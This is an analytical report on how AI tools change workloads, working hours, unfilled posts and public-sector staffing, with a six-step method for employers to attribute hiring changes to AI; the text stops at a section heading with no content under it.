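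Better agents may not reduce the interruptions. In a 2025 study of its engineers, Anthropic found that the number of actions its coding agent took between human inputs had risen from about 10 to around 20 in six months. An engineer who responded by running twice as many agents would get as many requests for input as before.

### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review, and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

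The study used difference-in-differences to compare developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, because it put no limit on how much AI its staff could use.

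Working longer explains only a little of the increase in pull requests. Developers were active about one more day a month, and the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues attribute at most a fifth of the increase to extra working days.

Much of the added burden fell on code reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. For a reviewer who had been checking 30 a month at 20 minutes each, that would add ten hours a month. Reviewers seem to have avoided some of that extra time by looking less closely, because more and more of them approved changes without leaving a comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the code than people did.

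So far, lighter checking has not produced more visible rework. The rate at which developers reversed changes and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no significant difference in how much was gone within 90 days. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but reversal rates do not measure whether anyone still understands the code well enough to change it in two years.

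The company's measure recorded the faster output but not the extra reviewing. A manager using it to set next year's staffing would probably conclude that the company needed fewer engineers, even though those doing the reviewing were already stretched.

### Empty posts and wider jobs

The load on existing staff also grows when an employer does not replace people who leave. Suppose ten people share a department's work equally, two resign, and the amount of work stays the same. The remaining eight each have 25% more to do. AI would have to cut the time per task by 20% for them to work no harder than before. If it cuts the time by 10%, eight people must do the work of nine, and each has 12.5% more to do.

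The employer could report that AI had saved two posts, when AI had replaced only one of the two leavers and the remaining staff were covering for the other. An employer that uses attrition to measure AI's effect counts any extra effort by staff as a saving from AI. At the average time saving that Humlum and Vestergaard found in Denmark, about 3%, extra effort would account for nearly all of the two posts.

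Jobs also widen when AI lets people do work that used to need a specialist. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, engineers said they could succeed at technical tasks beyond their usual expertise, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest proportional rise in pull requests, although they probably started from a low number. The executives who began writing their own database queries instead of hiring junior analysts took on part of an analyst's job. If an employer leaves the specialist's post empty, other staff share that work on top of their existing jobs.

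### Longer days in American time diaries

Respondents to the American Time Use Survey account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks, including evenings and unpaid work, so their diaries can show hours that a payroll misses. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses about 124,000 of these diaries from 2004 to 2023, excluding the technology sector.

The main test compares 2022 with 2023, before and after ChatGPT spread, across occupations with different exposure to generative AI. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. The average person in the sample worked 35.2 hours, so the increase in work is more than a tenth.

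That increase seems too large for ChatGPT to have caused alone. If the share of people using it at work in 2023 was a third higher in the more exposed occupation, and only those people worked longer, each of them would have had to add about 11 hours a week. The calculation allows for changes that affected a whole industry or state that year, but not for changes specific to office occupations, such as a shift in where people worked.

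Jiang and colleagues also tested the full twenty years, measuring exposure by how closely the tasks in an occupation matched the text of AI patents. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. The smaller estimate is more believable, since people in highly exposed occupations, such as computer managers, may always have worked longer. But most of those years came before generative AI, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

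Jiang and colleagues explain the longer days with a standard economic model of an employer and a worker. The worker's pay is a fixed sum plus a share of what they produce, and the employer sees output, which depends partly on luck. In the textbook version, the best share to offer is:

*share = p² ÷ (p² + r × c × n)*

Here *p* is how much an hour of effort produces, *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and *n* is the amount of luck in measured output. If all four equal 1, the share is a half. If AI monitoring then halves *n*, the share rises to two-thirds and the worker's effort increases by a third. AI can therefore lengthen the day by making work more productive or by making effort easier to measure.

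The evidence for monitoring comes from the pandemic, when many employers began tracking staff at home. Among occupations that people could do remotely, hours rose more in those more exposed to AI monitoring tools. Workdays also lengthened more where a few employers dominated local hiring, so workers had less power to turn productivity gains into time off.

Covering for departed colleagues does not seem to explain these results, because Jiang and colleagues found almost no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment. But their data end in 2023, before most of the fall in young people's hiring, so the unfilled posts of 2025 and 2026 could still be adding to workloads.

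Danish payroll records showed no change in hours larger than 2%. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because payroll records cover only the hours an employer pays for and leave out the time a salaried employee spends on prompts after dinner.

### Less email and more rest

The study with the strongest research design in this field, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), found that AI saved time. Microsoft gave randomly chosen workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Over six months, those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%.

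Across everyone given access, including those who hardly used it, the drop was 1.3 hours. If only regular users changed their habits, the two figures imply that a little over a third of people became regular users. An earlier analysis, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms and found a smaller saving of half an hour a week on reading email. Workers also finished documents 12% faster.

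Time in meetings did not change significantly in either analysis. An employee can decide alone to read email summaries, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it. Less email does not necessarily mean a shorter day, either. Someone could save three hours on email and spend four on work they would once have passed to a colleague. That person could appear in one study as benefiting from AI and in another as overworked.

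South Korean workers seem to have taken most of the time AI saved them as leisure at work, the reverse of what Ranganathan and Ye saw. Suh and Oh (2026) draw this conclusion in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, based on a survey of 5,512 workers in mid-2025 for the country's central bank. Those who had used AI in the past week reported working 3.8% less, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The survey asked about time actually worked, without breaks or idle time. Workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008).

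People who saved time tended to be more satisfied, even if their output had not risen. But when Suh and Oh considered both the time saved and the kind of work that remained, relatively few people were clearly more satisfied. Half of AI users saved little or no time, and a small group reported that tasks took longer. All of these answers are people's own estimates.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from who decides how saved time is used. An employee whose manager doesn't know about the saving can take a longer break. One with ambitious colleagues or a public target to double output will find it harder to stop working. The tools also differ. Microsoft's trial, which ended in October 2024, tested an assistant that summarises and drafts, whereas Anthropic's staff in 2026 were supervising agents that work in parallel and interrupt them.

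Findings on work intensity also depend on which tasks are studied. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), 22 developers found set exercises less demanding with AI than without it. In their ordinary work, they rated the tasks on which they used AI as more mentally demanding, but also as more productive. They may have used AI for their hardest problems, which would explain the higher ratings for mental demand. Set exercises avoid this bias by giving everyone the same tasks, but they cannot show what work people take on when they have more time.

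### What each measure misses

An employer that wants to know whether its staff are working harder has several records to choose from, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can pick up | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded hours | Overtime and longer shifts | Unpaid evenings, and harder work in the same hours | Low, since payroll already holds them |
| After-hours activity | Work spreading into evenings and weekends | Work away from a screen, and whether people chose their hours | High for individuals, lower for team totals |
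| Volume per person | Rising caseloads and output | Whether AI or the person did the extra work | Moderate |
| Checking and rework time | Work that AI creates | Checks that people skip, and faults that appear later | High if software times each person |
| Sickness absence | Lasting strain | Strain that people work through, and causes outside work | High, because it involves health |
| Staff surveys | Fatigue, lost breaks and pressure | People who have left, and what staff are afraid to say | Low if anonymous |

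Email and software systems record after-hours activity automatically, but it can overstate how long people work. One message at ten at night can make a working day look four hours longer, even if the sender spent those hours with their children. AI agents add to the problem, because some of the activity logged at midnight may be software finishing a job that a person started at six. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of the entries in the review records, and the researchers had to separate them out before they could time human reviews.

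Volume per person is easy to distort once an employer sets a target for it, because people can split one piece of work into two or choose simpler cases. He et al. checked for this and found that the extra pull requests were larger, with proportionally more new features and fixes, so the developers had not met the target by splitting up their work. Employers who rely on such a count should make the same check.

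Sickness absence rises late, often after months of strain, and a bad flu season can hide the change. An understaffed team may also take less sick leave because nobody can cover. Surveys are the most direct way to learn whether people have stopped taking lunch breaks, but they depend on memory. Ye's interviews show that people can feel energised by each hour of AI-assisted work but worn out over a month, so their answers also depend on the period the question covers.

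Employers could also use most of these records to watch individuals. Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic using calendars, internal messages and logs of AI use, which together would let a manager follow an employee through most of a day. They describe private work there, such as unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

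Measurement becomes surveillance when an employer follows named people continuously, reads the content of their work instead of counting it, or uses the results to judge them. A monthly total of weekend activity across a department of 80 can indicate overload. If the same data were sorted by name and shown to a line manager, the manager could reward whoever worked on Sunday. Monitoring may then produce the long hours it was meant to detect, as Jiang and colleagues' pandemic results suggest.

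Watching people closely also makes the data worse. Some employees at Anthropic's customers were already hiding the hours that AI saved them, and they would have more reason to do so if their employer used those hours to raise targets or leave posts unfilled. Reporting only team totals gives individuals some protection, but only if the team is large enough. In a team of three, a manager who knows that two people were on holiday can tell who worked the late nights.

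## Public employers: the British civil service and New York State

Governments seldom make their own staff redundant, so counting redundancies is an especially poor way to measure AI's effect on public employment. The British civil service is a useful test case because it gave thousands of officials an AI assistant and publishes detailed figures on who joins and leaves. New York State has passed a law against replacing its employees with AI.

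### Approved posts and fixed budgets

A private firm can hire more people if it expects them to bring in more than they cost. A government department usually has a list of approved posts, each with a set grade, and a budget that does not automatically grow when the department does more work. When someone leaves, the manager may need senior approval to refill the post, which is known as vacancy control. Ministers who want savings can set a headcount target, which limits the number of staff, or a cost target, which lets departments choose between fewer staff and cheaper staff.

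Laws, contracts and union agreements make permanent public employees hard to dismiss, so governments that want fewer of them often pay them to leave. British government employers use voluntary exits, voluntary redundancies and compulsory redundancies, according to the National Audit Office. In March 2025 ministers also announced "mutually agreed exits", which let someone leave when their job is safe but they lack the skills it will need. An official whose skills AI had made less useful could leave that way.

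The Cabinet Office publishes separate statistics on redundancies, in *Civil Service voluntary and compulsory redundancy scheme leavers* (2026), and on voluntary exits, in *Civil Service voluntary exit scheme leavers* (2026). The redundancy figures therefore leave out officials who were paid to leave under a voluntary exit scheme.

The quality of a public service can also change before its staffing does. A benefits office might have 50 caseworkers who each settle 20 claims a week, just enough to deal with the 1,000 that arrive. If five leave without being replaced and AI cuts the time per claim by 4%, the remaining 45 can settle about 937 a week, and the backlog grows by more than 3,000 claims in a year. A company this far behind would lose customers, but claimants have nowhere else to go, so they wait. If the five had stayed, the same AI tool would have helped the office clear an existing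 backlog with no change in its staffing figures.

The office might also keep the same pay budget but replace several junior drafters with fewer, more senior checkers. Headcount would fall without saving money, and the only sign of AI would be a change in grades.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff at twelve organisations, including the tax authority and the Home Office. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. This is about 6% of working time, twice the average that Danish chatbot users reported.

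The figure comes from a survey towards the end of the trial. Users chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The researchers used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. About 17% noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported over half an hour. Nobody timed the work, and the trial had no comparison group.

Only 7,115 people answered the survey, a little over a third of those with licences, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Among them, 39% used it several times a day. At the Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, only about 30% of licence holders used it at all on a typical working day, according to Microsoft's records. If non-respondents saved half as much time as respondents, the average for all 20,000 would be under 18 minutes a day.

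The trial also could not establish what people did with the time they saved. More than 70% of respondents agreed that Copilot reduced the time they spent on routine tasks and searching for information, and let them spend more on strategic work. These answers are encouraging about job quality, but they do not show whether departments needed fewer people.

The Department for Work and Pensions compared its Copilot users with non-users. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. But the department had not allocated the licences at random or surveyed people beforehand, so the users may have been happier to begin with.

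### Diaries at the Department for Business and Trade

For its part of the trial, the Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 Copilot licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without it. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws on 300 of these diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

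In an unusual correction, the department counted time as lost if someone did not use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot. An official who spent 20 minutes using Copilot to make a picture that a briefing didn't need would score minus 20 minutes, however long the picture would have taken by hand.

| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after the correction |
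|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The correction may understate Copilot's value, since an extra piece of analysis could be worth having. But it is right for estimating the effect on staffing, because time spent on work that nobody would otherwise have done does not free a post.

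The diaries still depend on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken, so the researchers also watched six officials do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. The Copilot users summarised reports better and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this, but the slide results are a reason not to count speed as a saving when somebody else has to correct the work.

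The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Six colleagues without licences told the researchers that they had not noticed an improvement either. These findings are only weak evidence that productivity did not rise, because it was not a main aim of the evaluation and the researchers collected little data on it. Some interviewees had spent the saved time on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

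### Time saved and money saved

A budget saving is money a department no longer needs, and the finance ministry can take it away. Saved time becomes a budget saving only if the department then spends less, usually by employing fewer people.

Suppose a department gives Copilot to 1,800 staff and each of them really saves 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Together they save the working time of 104 people. If a post costs £50,000 a year, that time is worth £5.2 million a year. But the department still pays 1,800 salaries, and it now pays for licences.

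To cut the pay bill, the department has to leave a post empty when someone leaves and have the remaining staff cover the work in the time Copilot saves them. A team of 18 saves about one post's worth of time, but a team of six saves only a third of that. Resignations also may not come from the teams where Copilot helps most. If the department leaves 20 posts empty, it saves £1 million. Licences at an assumed £250 each cost £450,000, so the net budget saving is £550,000, about a tenth of the value of the time saved.

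Exit payments delay the saving further. The National Audit Office expects more than 8,500 officials to leave under current schemes by March 2027, at a cost of £536 million, or about £63,000 each. At that rate, the 20 departures would cost £1.26 million, which the department would need more than two years to recover.

A department can also benefit without its budget falling. If a growing caseload would have required 20 more people, AI may let the department manage with the staff it has. This saving is real, but it is measured against a forecast, and a department that wants to keep its budget has reason to make that forecast high.

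Horton (2025) reports in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* that the British government aims for £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector, with AI tools central to the plan. Faster work can count towards a productivity target even if every salary stays in the budget, so ministers could report good progress while freeing very little money for other spending.

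### A smaller budget and a larger civil service

Cost is the main limit on the size of the British civil service. The 2025 spending review told departments to cut their administration budgets by 11% in real terms by 2028–29 and by 16% a year later. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the last step "perhaps implausible". Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, talked of cutting around 10,000 jobs, but the institute noted that this was not a target and approved of her decision not to set one.

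Staff numbers have kept rising. Civil Service World's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (2026) reports that full-time equivalent staffing is at its highest since 2005. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports that 42,855 people joined and 37,945 left in the year to March 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the leavers resigned or retired. Another 2,690 left through voluntary exit schemes, more than four times as many as the year before but only 7% of departures.

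We cannot tell from these totals whether AI has reduced the need for officials. If the 20,000 people in the Copilot trial had each saved 26 minutes a day and departments had left an equivalent number of posts unfilled, the civil service would have lost about 1,150 posts. It grew by more than four times that in the latest year, partly because the tax authority was recruiting, which could have hidden a loss of that size. The data are equally consistent with AI having had no effect, which may be the better guess for the 2024 version of Copilot, given how little the trials could establish.

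Departments would still need to cut between 29,000 and 40,000 jobs to meet the cost target, according to a think tank's estimate reported in Civil Service World's *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*, but they had planned only 8,583 voluntary exits. The lower estimate is close to the number of officials who resigned or retired last year. Departments could in principle make the whole cut through attrition, but many of those who leave are front-line staff whom the administration budgets do not pay for. Turnover is also at a five-year low of 6.9%, which slows any reduction through attrition.

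Departments are cutting staff by paying people to leave and by not filling vacancies. The Treasury wants to lose 300 jobs by 2030, about 200 through a voluntary scheme and the rest through attrition (Markson, *HM Treasury planning 300 job cuts*, 2026). The Cabinet Office fell from 6,190 to 5,390 full-time equivalent staff in one quarter of 2025 (Markson, *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter*, 2026). In Scotland, the government's top official has said that some posts, including leadership ones, "will not be replaced as people leave" (Civil Service World, *Scottish Government*, 2026).

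The people who leave under voluntary exit schemes may not be those whose work AI can do. One scheme excluded digital experts, high performers and anyone working on a government priority, according to Civil Service World's *Voluntary exits*. A score of how exposed each job is to AI would not have predicted those exclusions. In the United States, Akram's *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* (2026) argues that the federal job cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size, and AI was not the reason for them.

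Ministers have linked a smaller civil service to AI, but seldom to AI alone. In March 2025 Reeves announced £3.25 billion for AI tools and other reforms while aiming to cut 10,000 back-office posts (Computing, *Reeves puts £3.25bn bet on public sector AI and tech*). Andy Burnham's government wants a "smaller and more strategic" civil service and ties that aim to handing powers to local areas (Civil Service World, *Civil service 'must become smaller and more strategic', Burnham says*, 2026). In October's Budget the new chancellor, John Healey, promised a "digital overhaul" of government to reduce spending, and less duplication between central and local government (Pye, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* argues that he has yet to back up such announcements.

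The budget cuts came first, which makes it harder to attribute job losses to AI. A department that must spend 11% less will lose posts with or without AI, and may then buy AI to help the remaining staff cope. Its records would show more AI and fewer people, even though the job losses had led to the purchase. The Department for Business and Trade may be an example. It plans to cut 1,500 jobs, according to the Institute for Government, and in July it drew criticism for an "AI-enabled" restructure (Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust*, 2026). Its own evaluation had found no robust evidence that Copilot raised productivity. The department may be relying on newer tools, cutting jobs in anticipation of gains from AI, or describing cuts required by the spending review as AI-enabled.

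Union pressure may lead departments to make more of their cuts by leaving posts empty. The Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which represents about 170,000 civil servants, wants guarantees against compulsory redundancies, according to *The Re:View 16 October 2026* (Kaye, 2026). PCS says more than 100,000 of its members are due to strike on 17 December over pay, job security and conditions. The union also wants an end to job-cut programmes, but if it won only the guarantees, departments would still have to meet the cost target through voluntary exits and unfilled vacancies.

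### New York's LOADinG Act

New York State has put a guarantee of this kind into law, aimed specifically at AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, in December 2024, and legislators amended it in 2025. It sets rules for disclosing the state's automated systems and protects employees of the state, its agencies and its public authorities.

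Under the Act, the state's use of AI must not lead to an employee's discharge, displacement or loss of position, reduce ordinary hours, pay or benefits, or weaken existing union agreements. The Act also bars the state from transferring its employees' current duties to an AI system. Read literally, this bars even an official from letting software write up the minutes of a meeting, though a union seems unlikely to object if the official kept the same job and pay.

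Unfilled vacancies are a harder case. A state licensing office with 200 staff might lose 14 of them to resignation or retirement in a year, start using an AI system to draft its decision letters, and refill only four of the posts. The office would have ten fewer people, but a count of dismissals would stay at zero because nobody had lost a job, hours or pay. New York's layoff notices would not reveal the change either, because only private employers file them.

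The office could argue that it had displaced nobody, since all 14 left by choice. A union could reply that the ten posts are lost positions, or that the AI system now performs the leavers' duties. The union would have to prove that the posts stayed empty because of AI, and the office could point to a tight budget instead. The order of events also matters, because if the office left the posts empty to save money and bought the AI system a year later to clear the backlog, no employee would have been performing those duties when the software took them over.

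In this example, the ten applicants who would have got the jobs have the most to lose. They were never state employees, so the Act may not cover them. Strong protection for existing staff had a similar limit in German factories, where workers kept their jobs but plants hired fewer young people.

The Act also makes the dismissal count less informative. A state that obeys it will report no dismissals due to AI, whether AI is doing a tenth of the work or none. Agencies also have a reason not to mention AI when they explain empty posts, because a manager who wrote that software had made a post unnecessary would give the union evidence against the agency.

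## How an employer can measure and attribute the effects

A state office or company that leaves ten posts empty without recording why cannot work out two years later whether AI was the cause. The managers who decided may have moved on, and the finance team will have revised the staffing plan several times. To measure AI's effect, an employer has to start collecting evidence before it introduces the tools.

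### Step 1: save the plan and sample people's time

Before anyone uses an AI tool, the employer saves a dated, read-only copy of its workforce plan. For each team, the copy lists current staff, expected leavers, planned hires and contractor hours, and separates replacement hires from new posts. It also records the workload the planners assumed, so the employer can later correct for changes unrelated to AI. Suppose an insurer planned for 120 claims handlers because it expected 12,000 claims a month, or 100 each. If 11,400 arrive, it would need only 114 handlers even without AI, so weak demand explains six of the missing posts.

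Managers may already have trimmed that plan in anticipation of AI, so the employer should also keep the last one written before anyone discussed the purchase.

The employer also needs to know how people spend their time. Over two weeks, it can send on-screen messages to a random sample of staff at random moments, asking which task they are doing. If 100 people answer ten times each and 200 of the 1,000 answers are "writing letters", staff spend about 20% of their time on letters. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be alike. The National Academies point out that official lists of the tasks in each occupation change slowly, so the employer should draw up its own list with the people who do the work.

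The employer repeats the sample six months later, so nobody has to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. That guesswork was a weakness of the diaries at Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Suppose letters now take 12% of the handlers' time, and checking the AI's drafts, a task that did not exist before, takes 3%. For 100 handlers on a 35-hour week, letters used to take 700 hours a week and now take 525, including the checking. If the handlers send as many letters as before, the tool has freed 175 hours a week, the time of five full-time staff. The employer has to count the letters too, because a quiet month could also reduce the hours.

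### Step 2: record how each team uses AI

Licence numbers are a poor guide to how much staff use an AI tool. Each month the employer should record the share of each team that used the tool, the processes that AI runs without a person starting each piece of work, and the date of any upgrade.

The number of business functions that use AI may matter more than the number of people who use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses questions about AI that the US Census Bureau added to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Firms that used AI across more business functions and invested more in running it were more likely to have cut employment. After accounting for those two factors, use of AI for individual workers' tasks had no significant link to falling headcount. Firms that were already shrinking may have automated more, so this doesn't establish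 that AI caused the cuts. It is still a good reason to record which business functions use AI, as well as how many people use it.

The employer also has to decide at the start what counts as AI use and keep to that definition. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the bureau's survey first asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and from November 2025 about AI in any business function. Reported use almost doubled, according to TechInformed, and the old and new figures are not comparable. A company that began by counting a coding assistant and later added the summaries in its email software would see a similar jump in reported use even if nobody's work had changed.

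### Step 3: log every vacancy decision

Whenever someone leaves, or the date for a planned new post arrives, the manager records within a week whether the post was filled, changed, delayed or cancelled, and why. A post that has been empty for 60 days gets an entry automatically, because many vacancies disappear without anyone deciding to cancel them.

| Post | Held before? | Decision | Main reason | Evidence |
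|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Yes | Cancelled | AI does the work now | Time spent on letters down from 20% to 12% |
| Claims handler | No, planned | Delayed to September | AI expected to do the work | Trial starts in June |
| Site inspector | Yes | Filled | – | – |
| Junior analyst | Yes | Changed to senior analyst | AI does part of the work | Managers write their own database queries |
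| Team secretary | Yes | Cancelled | Budget cut | Finance memo, 2 March |
| Contract programmers, 900 hours a month | Yes | Contract ended | Project finished | Project closure report |

The employer must keep entries for work that AI does now separate from entries for work it is expected to do, because the second kind are anticipatory cuts. Each anticipatory cut gets a review date. If AI is doing the work by then, the manager updates the recorded reason. If it isn't, the employer has to hire someone or admit that the work is going undone.

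The log also has to follow each chain of internal moves to its end. When a senior handler retires and the company promotes a junior one, the senior post is filled. If nobody replaces the junior, the missing hire is the graduate who would have started in the junior post.

Contractors never appear in headcount, so they need their own entries showing the hours bought, the work done and the country where they did it.

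The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, advises employers to tag their workforce actions in case a New York bill on AI reporting becomes law. It warns that posts left unfilled because of AI may be especially hard to attribute. This is much harder a year later, when the manager may have settled on a simpler explanation.

### Step 4: start teams at different times

Giving an AI tool to some teams before others creates a comparison group, but companies rarely do this on their own. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, firms that bought GitHub Copilot generally gave it to most of their technical staff.

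The best order for introducing AI is random. The employer pairs teams that do similar work and have hired at similar rates, then tosses a coin to decide which team in each pair goes first. It should randomise teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share work and vacancies belong to a team. Letting the keenest managers go first would bias the comparison, since their teams may already be growing faster.

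If directors won't accept random assignment, the next best option is to use dates set for another reason, such as those of GitHub's contract reviews. Raymond and Dillon point out that software vendors also sell upgrades and larger usage allowances at such reviews. An employer that didn't use this method for the first version of a tool could therefore still use it for the next.

Staff in the waiting teams may use chatbots anyway, as many Danish workers did, so the employer should record AI use in those teams too.

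### Step 5: compare the changes

A hypothetical company has 20 teams of 50 people. Ten teams get an AI tool in January, and the other ten get it in July.

| | Ten teams with AI | Ten teams waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 500 | 500 |
| Hires, July–December | 30 (6 per 100 staff) | 30 (6 per 100 staff) |
| Hires, January–June | 15 (3 per 100 staff) | 25 (5 per 100 staff) |
| Change | −15 | −5 |
| Redundancies, January–June | 0 | 0 |

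The teams with AI made 15 fewer hires than in the previous half-year, and the waiting teams made five fewer. A general slowdown therefore probably accounts for five of the 15, and the company attributes the other ten to AI. This is a small difference-in-differences comparison. If 30 people left each group between January and June, the teams with AI ended with 485 staff and the waiting teams with 495, a gap that a chief executive could easily miss.

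With so few hires, the estimated drop of ten could be due to chance. When people join independently of one another, the number who join in a given period typically varies by about the square root of the average. The four counts in the calculation (30, 15, 30 and 25) total 100, so the standard error of the estimate is about 10, and the 95% interval runs from about 30 fewer hires to 10 more.

The company can ignore the earlier half-year and compare 15 hires with 25, because a coin toss decided which teams went first. The standard error falls to about 6.3 (the square root of 40), and the interval runs from 22 fewer hires to two more. Even if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap of ten or more between the groups about 15% of the time.

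To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from five hires to three per 100 staff, the company would need about three times as many hires. It could get them from 1,500 staff in each group, or from 500 if half the company waited 18 months for the tool, which few companies would do. The Copilot study's estimate was imprecise even with 5,414 firms, so a single employer should not expect certainty.

Hiring also varies more than the square-root rule assumes, because a manager may take on four people at once. A shuffle test allows for this. Ten coin tosses could have come out in 1,024 ways, and a spreadsheet can calculate the hiring gap each would have produced from the same 20 team totals. If 200 of the 1,024 give a gap at least as large as the real one, luck is a plausible explanation.

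### Step 6: report a range

The log can help interpret the comparison. Suppose managers in the teams with AI left 15 posts empty. They recorded that AI was doing the work of six posts and that they expected it to do the work of three more, and they attributed the other six to weak sales. In total, they attributed nine empty posts to AI, close to the ten from the comparison.

In the waiting teams, managers blamed weak sales for three empty posts and left two others open because the tool was due in July. Those two are also an effect of AI, but the comparison included them in the slowdown. Excluding them, the slowdown accounts for three fewer hires in each group, and AI's effect on the first group rises from ten fewer hires to twelve. The correction is worth making, but it is small compared with the interval of 22 fewer hires to two more.

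| The company's report for January–June | Number |
|---|---|
| Fall in hires across all 20 teams | 20 |
| Hires lost to AI in the first ten teams, best estimate | 10 to 12 |
| 95% interval for the comparison | 22 fewer hires to 2 more |
| Anticipatory cuts, first ten teams | 3 |
| Anticipatory cuts, waiting teams | 2 |
| Redundancies | 0 |

The five anticipatory cuts stay on a separate line until their review dates. The first line also needs care, because a newspaper could easily report it as 20 jobs lost to AI.

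A report to staff or directors should also include the change in workload for remaining employees, who may be covering some of the empty posts.

### Public bodies, small firms and hiring freezes

Public bodies often have many offices doing the same job, such as tax offices or benefit centres, so they can introduce a new tool office by office more easily than most companies can. A budget cut may have come before the AI, so their log should include the dates of each budget decision and the AI purchase, the grade of each post and who refused permission to fill it. They should record waiting times and backlogs alongside it.

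The LOADinG Act gives New York State agencies a reason not to mention AI, so they could record facts instead of motives. For example, an agency could note who drafted licensing letters before a vacancy and who or what drafts them now. A union and the agency could then use the same evidence if they later argued about the motive.

At the invented company's hiring rate, a firm of 40 people would take on about five people a year. If it hired three the next year, no statistical method could establish why. It could still keep the log, which would be short, and sample people's time before and after adopting a tool. It would then report in words, for example that two people left, the firm replaced only one of them, and the accounting software now does most of the invoicing. Ten similar firms could pool their logs through a trade association and randomise the order in which they adopt a tool, though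 competitors may not want to.

Many small firms that measure AI's effect on their workforce will find none. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce and the technology company Atos. Among small and medium-sized firms using AI, 95% said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% said job roles had not changed. This contrasts with the Danish central bank's finding that employment at small firms that adopted AI fell well below its trend. Some British owners may have considered only the people they employ and overlooked those they would otherwise have hired, but AI may also have had less effect on British firms.

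During a company-wide hiring freeze, hires drop to zero in every team, so finding no difference between the groups doesn't show that AI had no effect. Managers can still log the posts they would have asked to fill. If those requests fall from 6 to 3 per 100 staff in the teams with AI and from 6 to 5 elsewhere, the same calculation applies. This evidence is weaker because some managers stop logging posts they know would be refused.

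If everyone also got the tool on the same day, the company can only compare its hiring with what it would have done at the same level of sales in earlier years, or with hiring at similar firms. It may have to report that it can't separate the effects of AI from those of the freeze. The company should log the freeze and the directors' reasons for it. If they ordered it because they expected AI to do the work, it counts as one large anticipatory cut.

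### Objections to measuring

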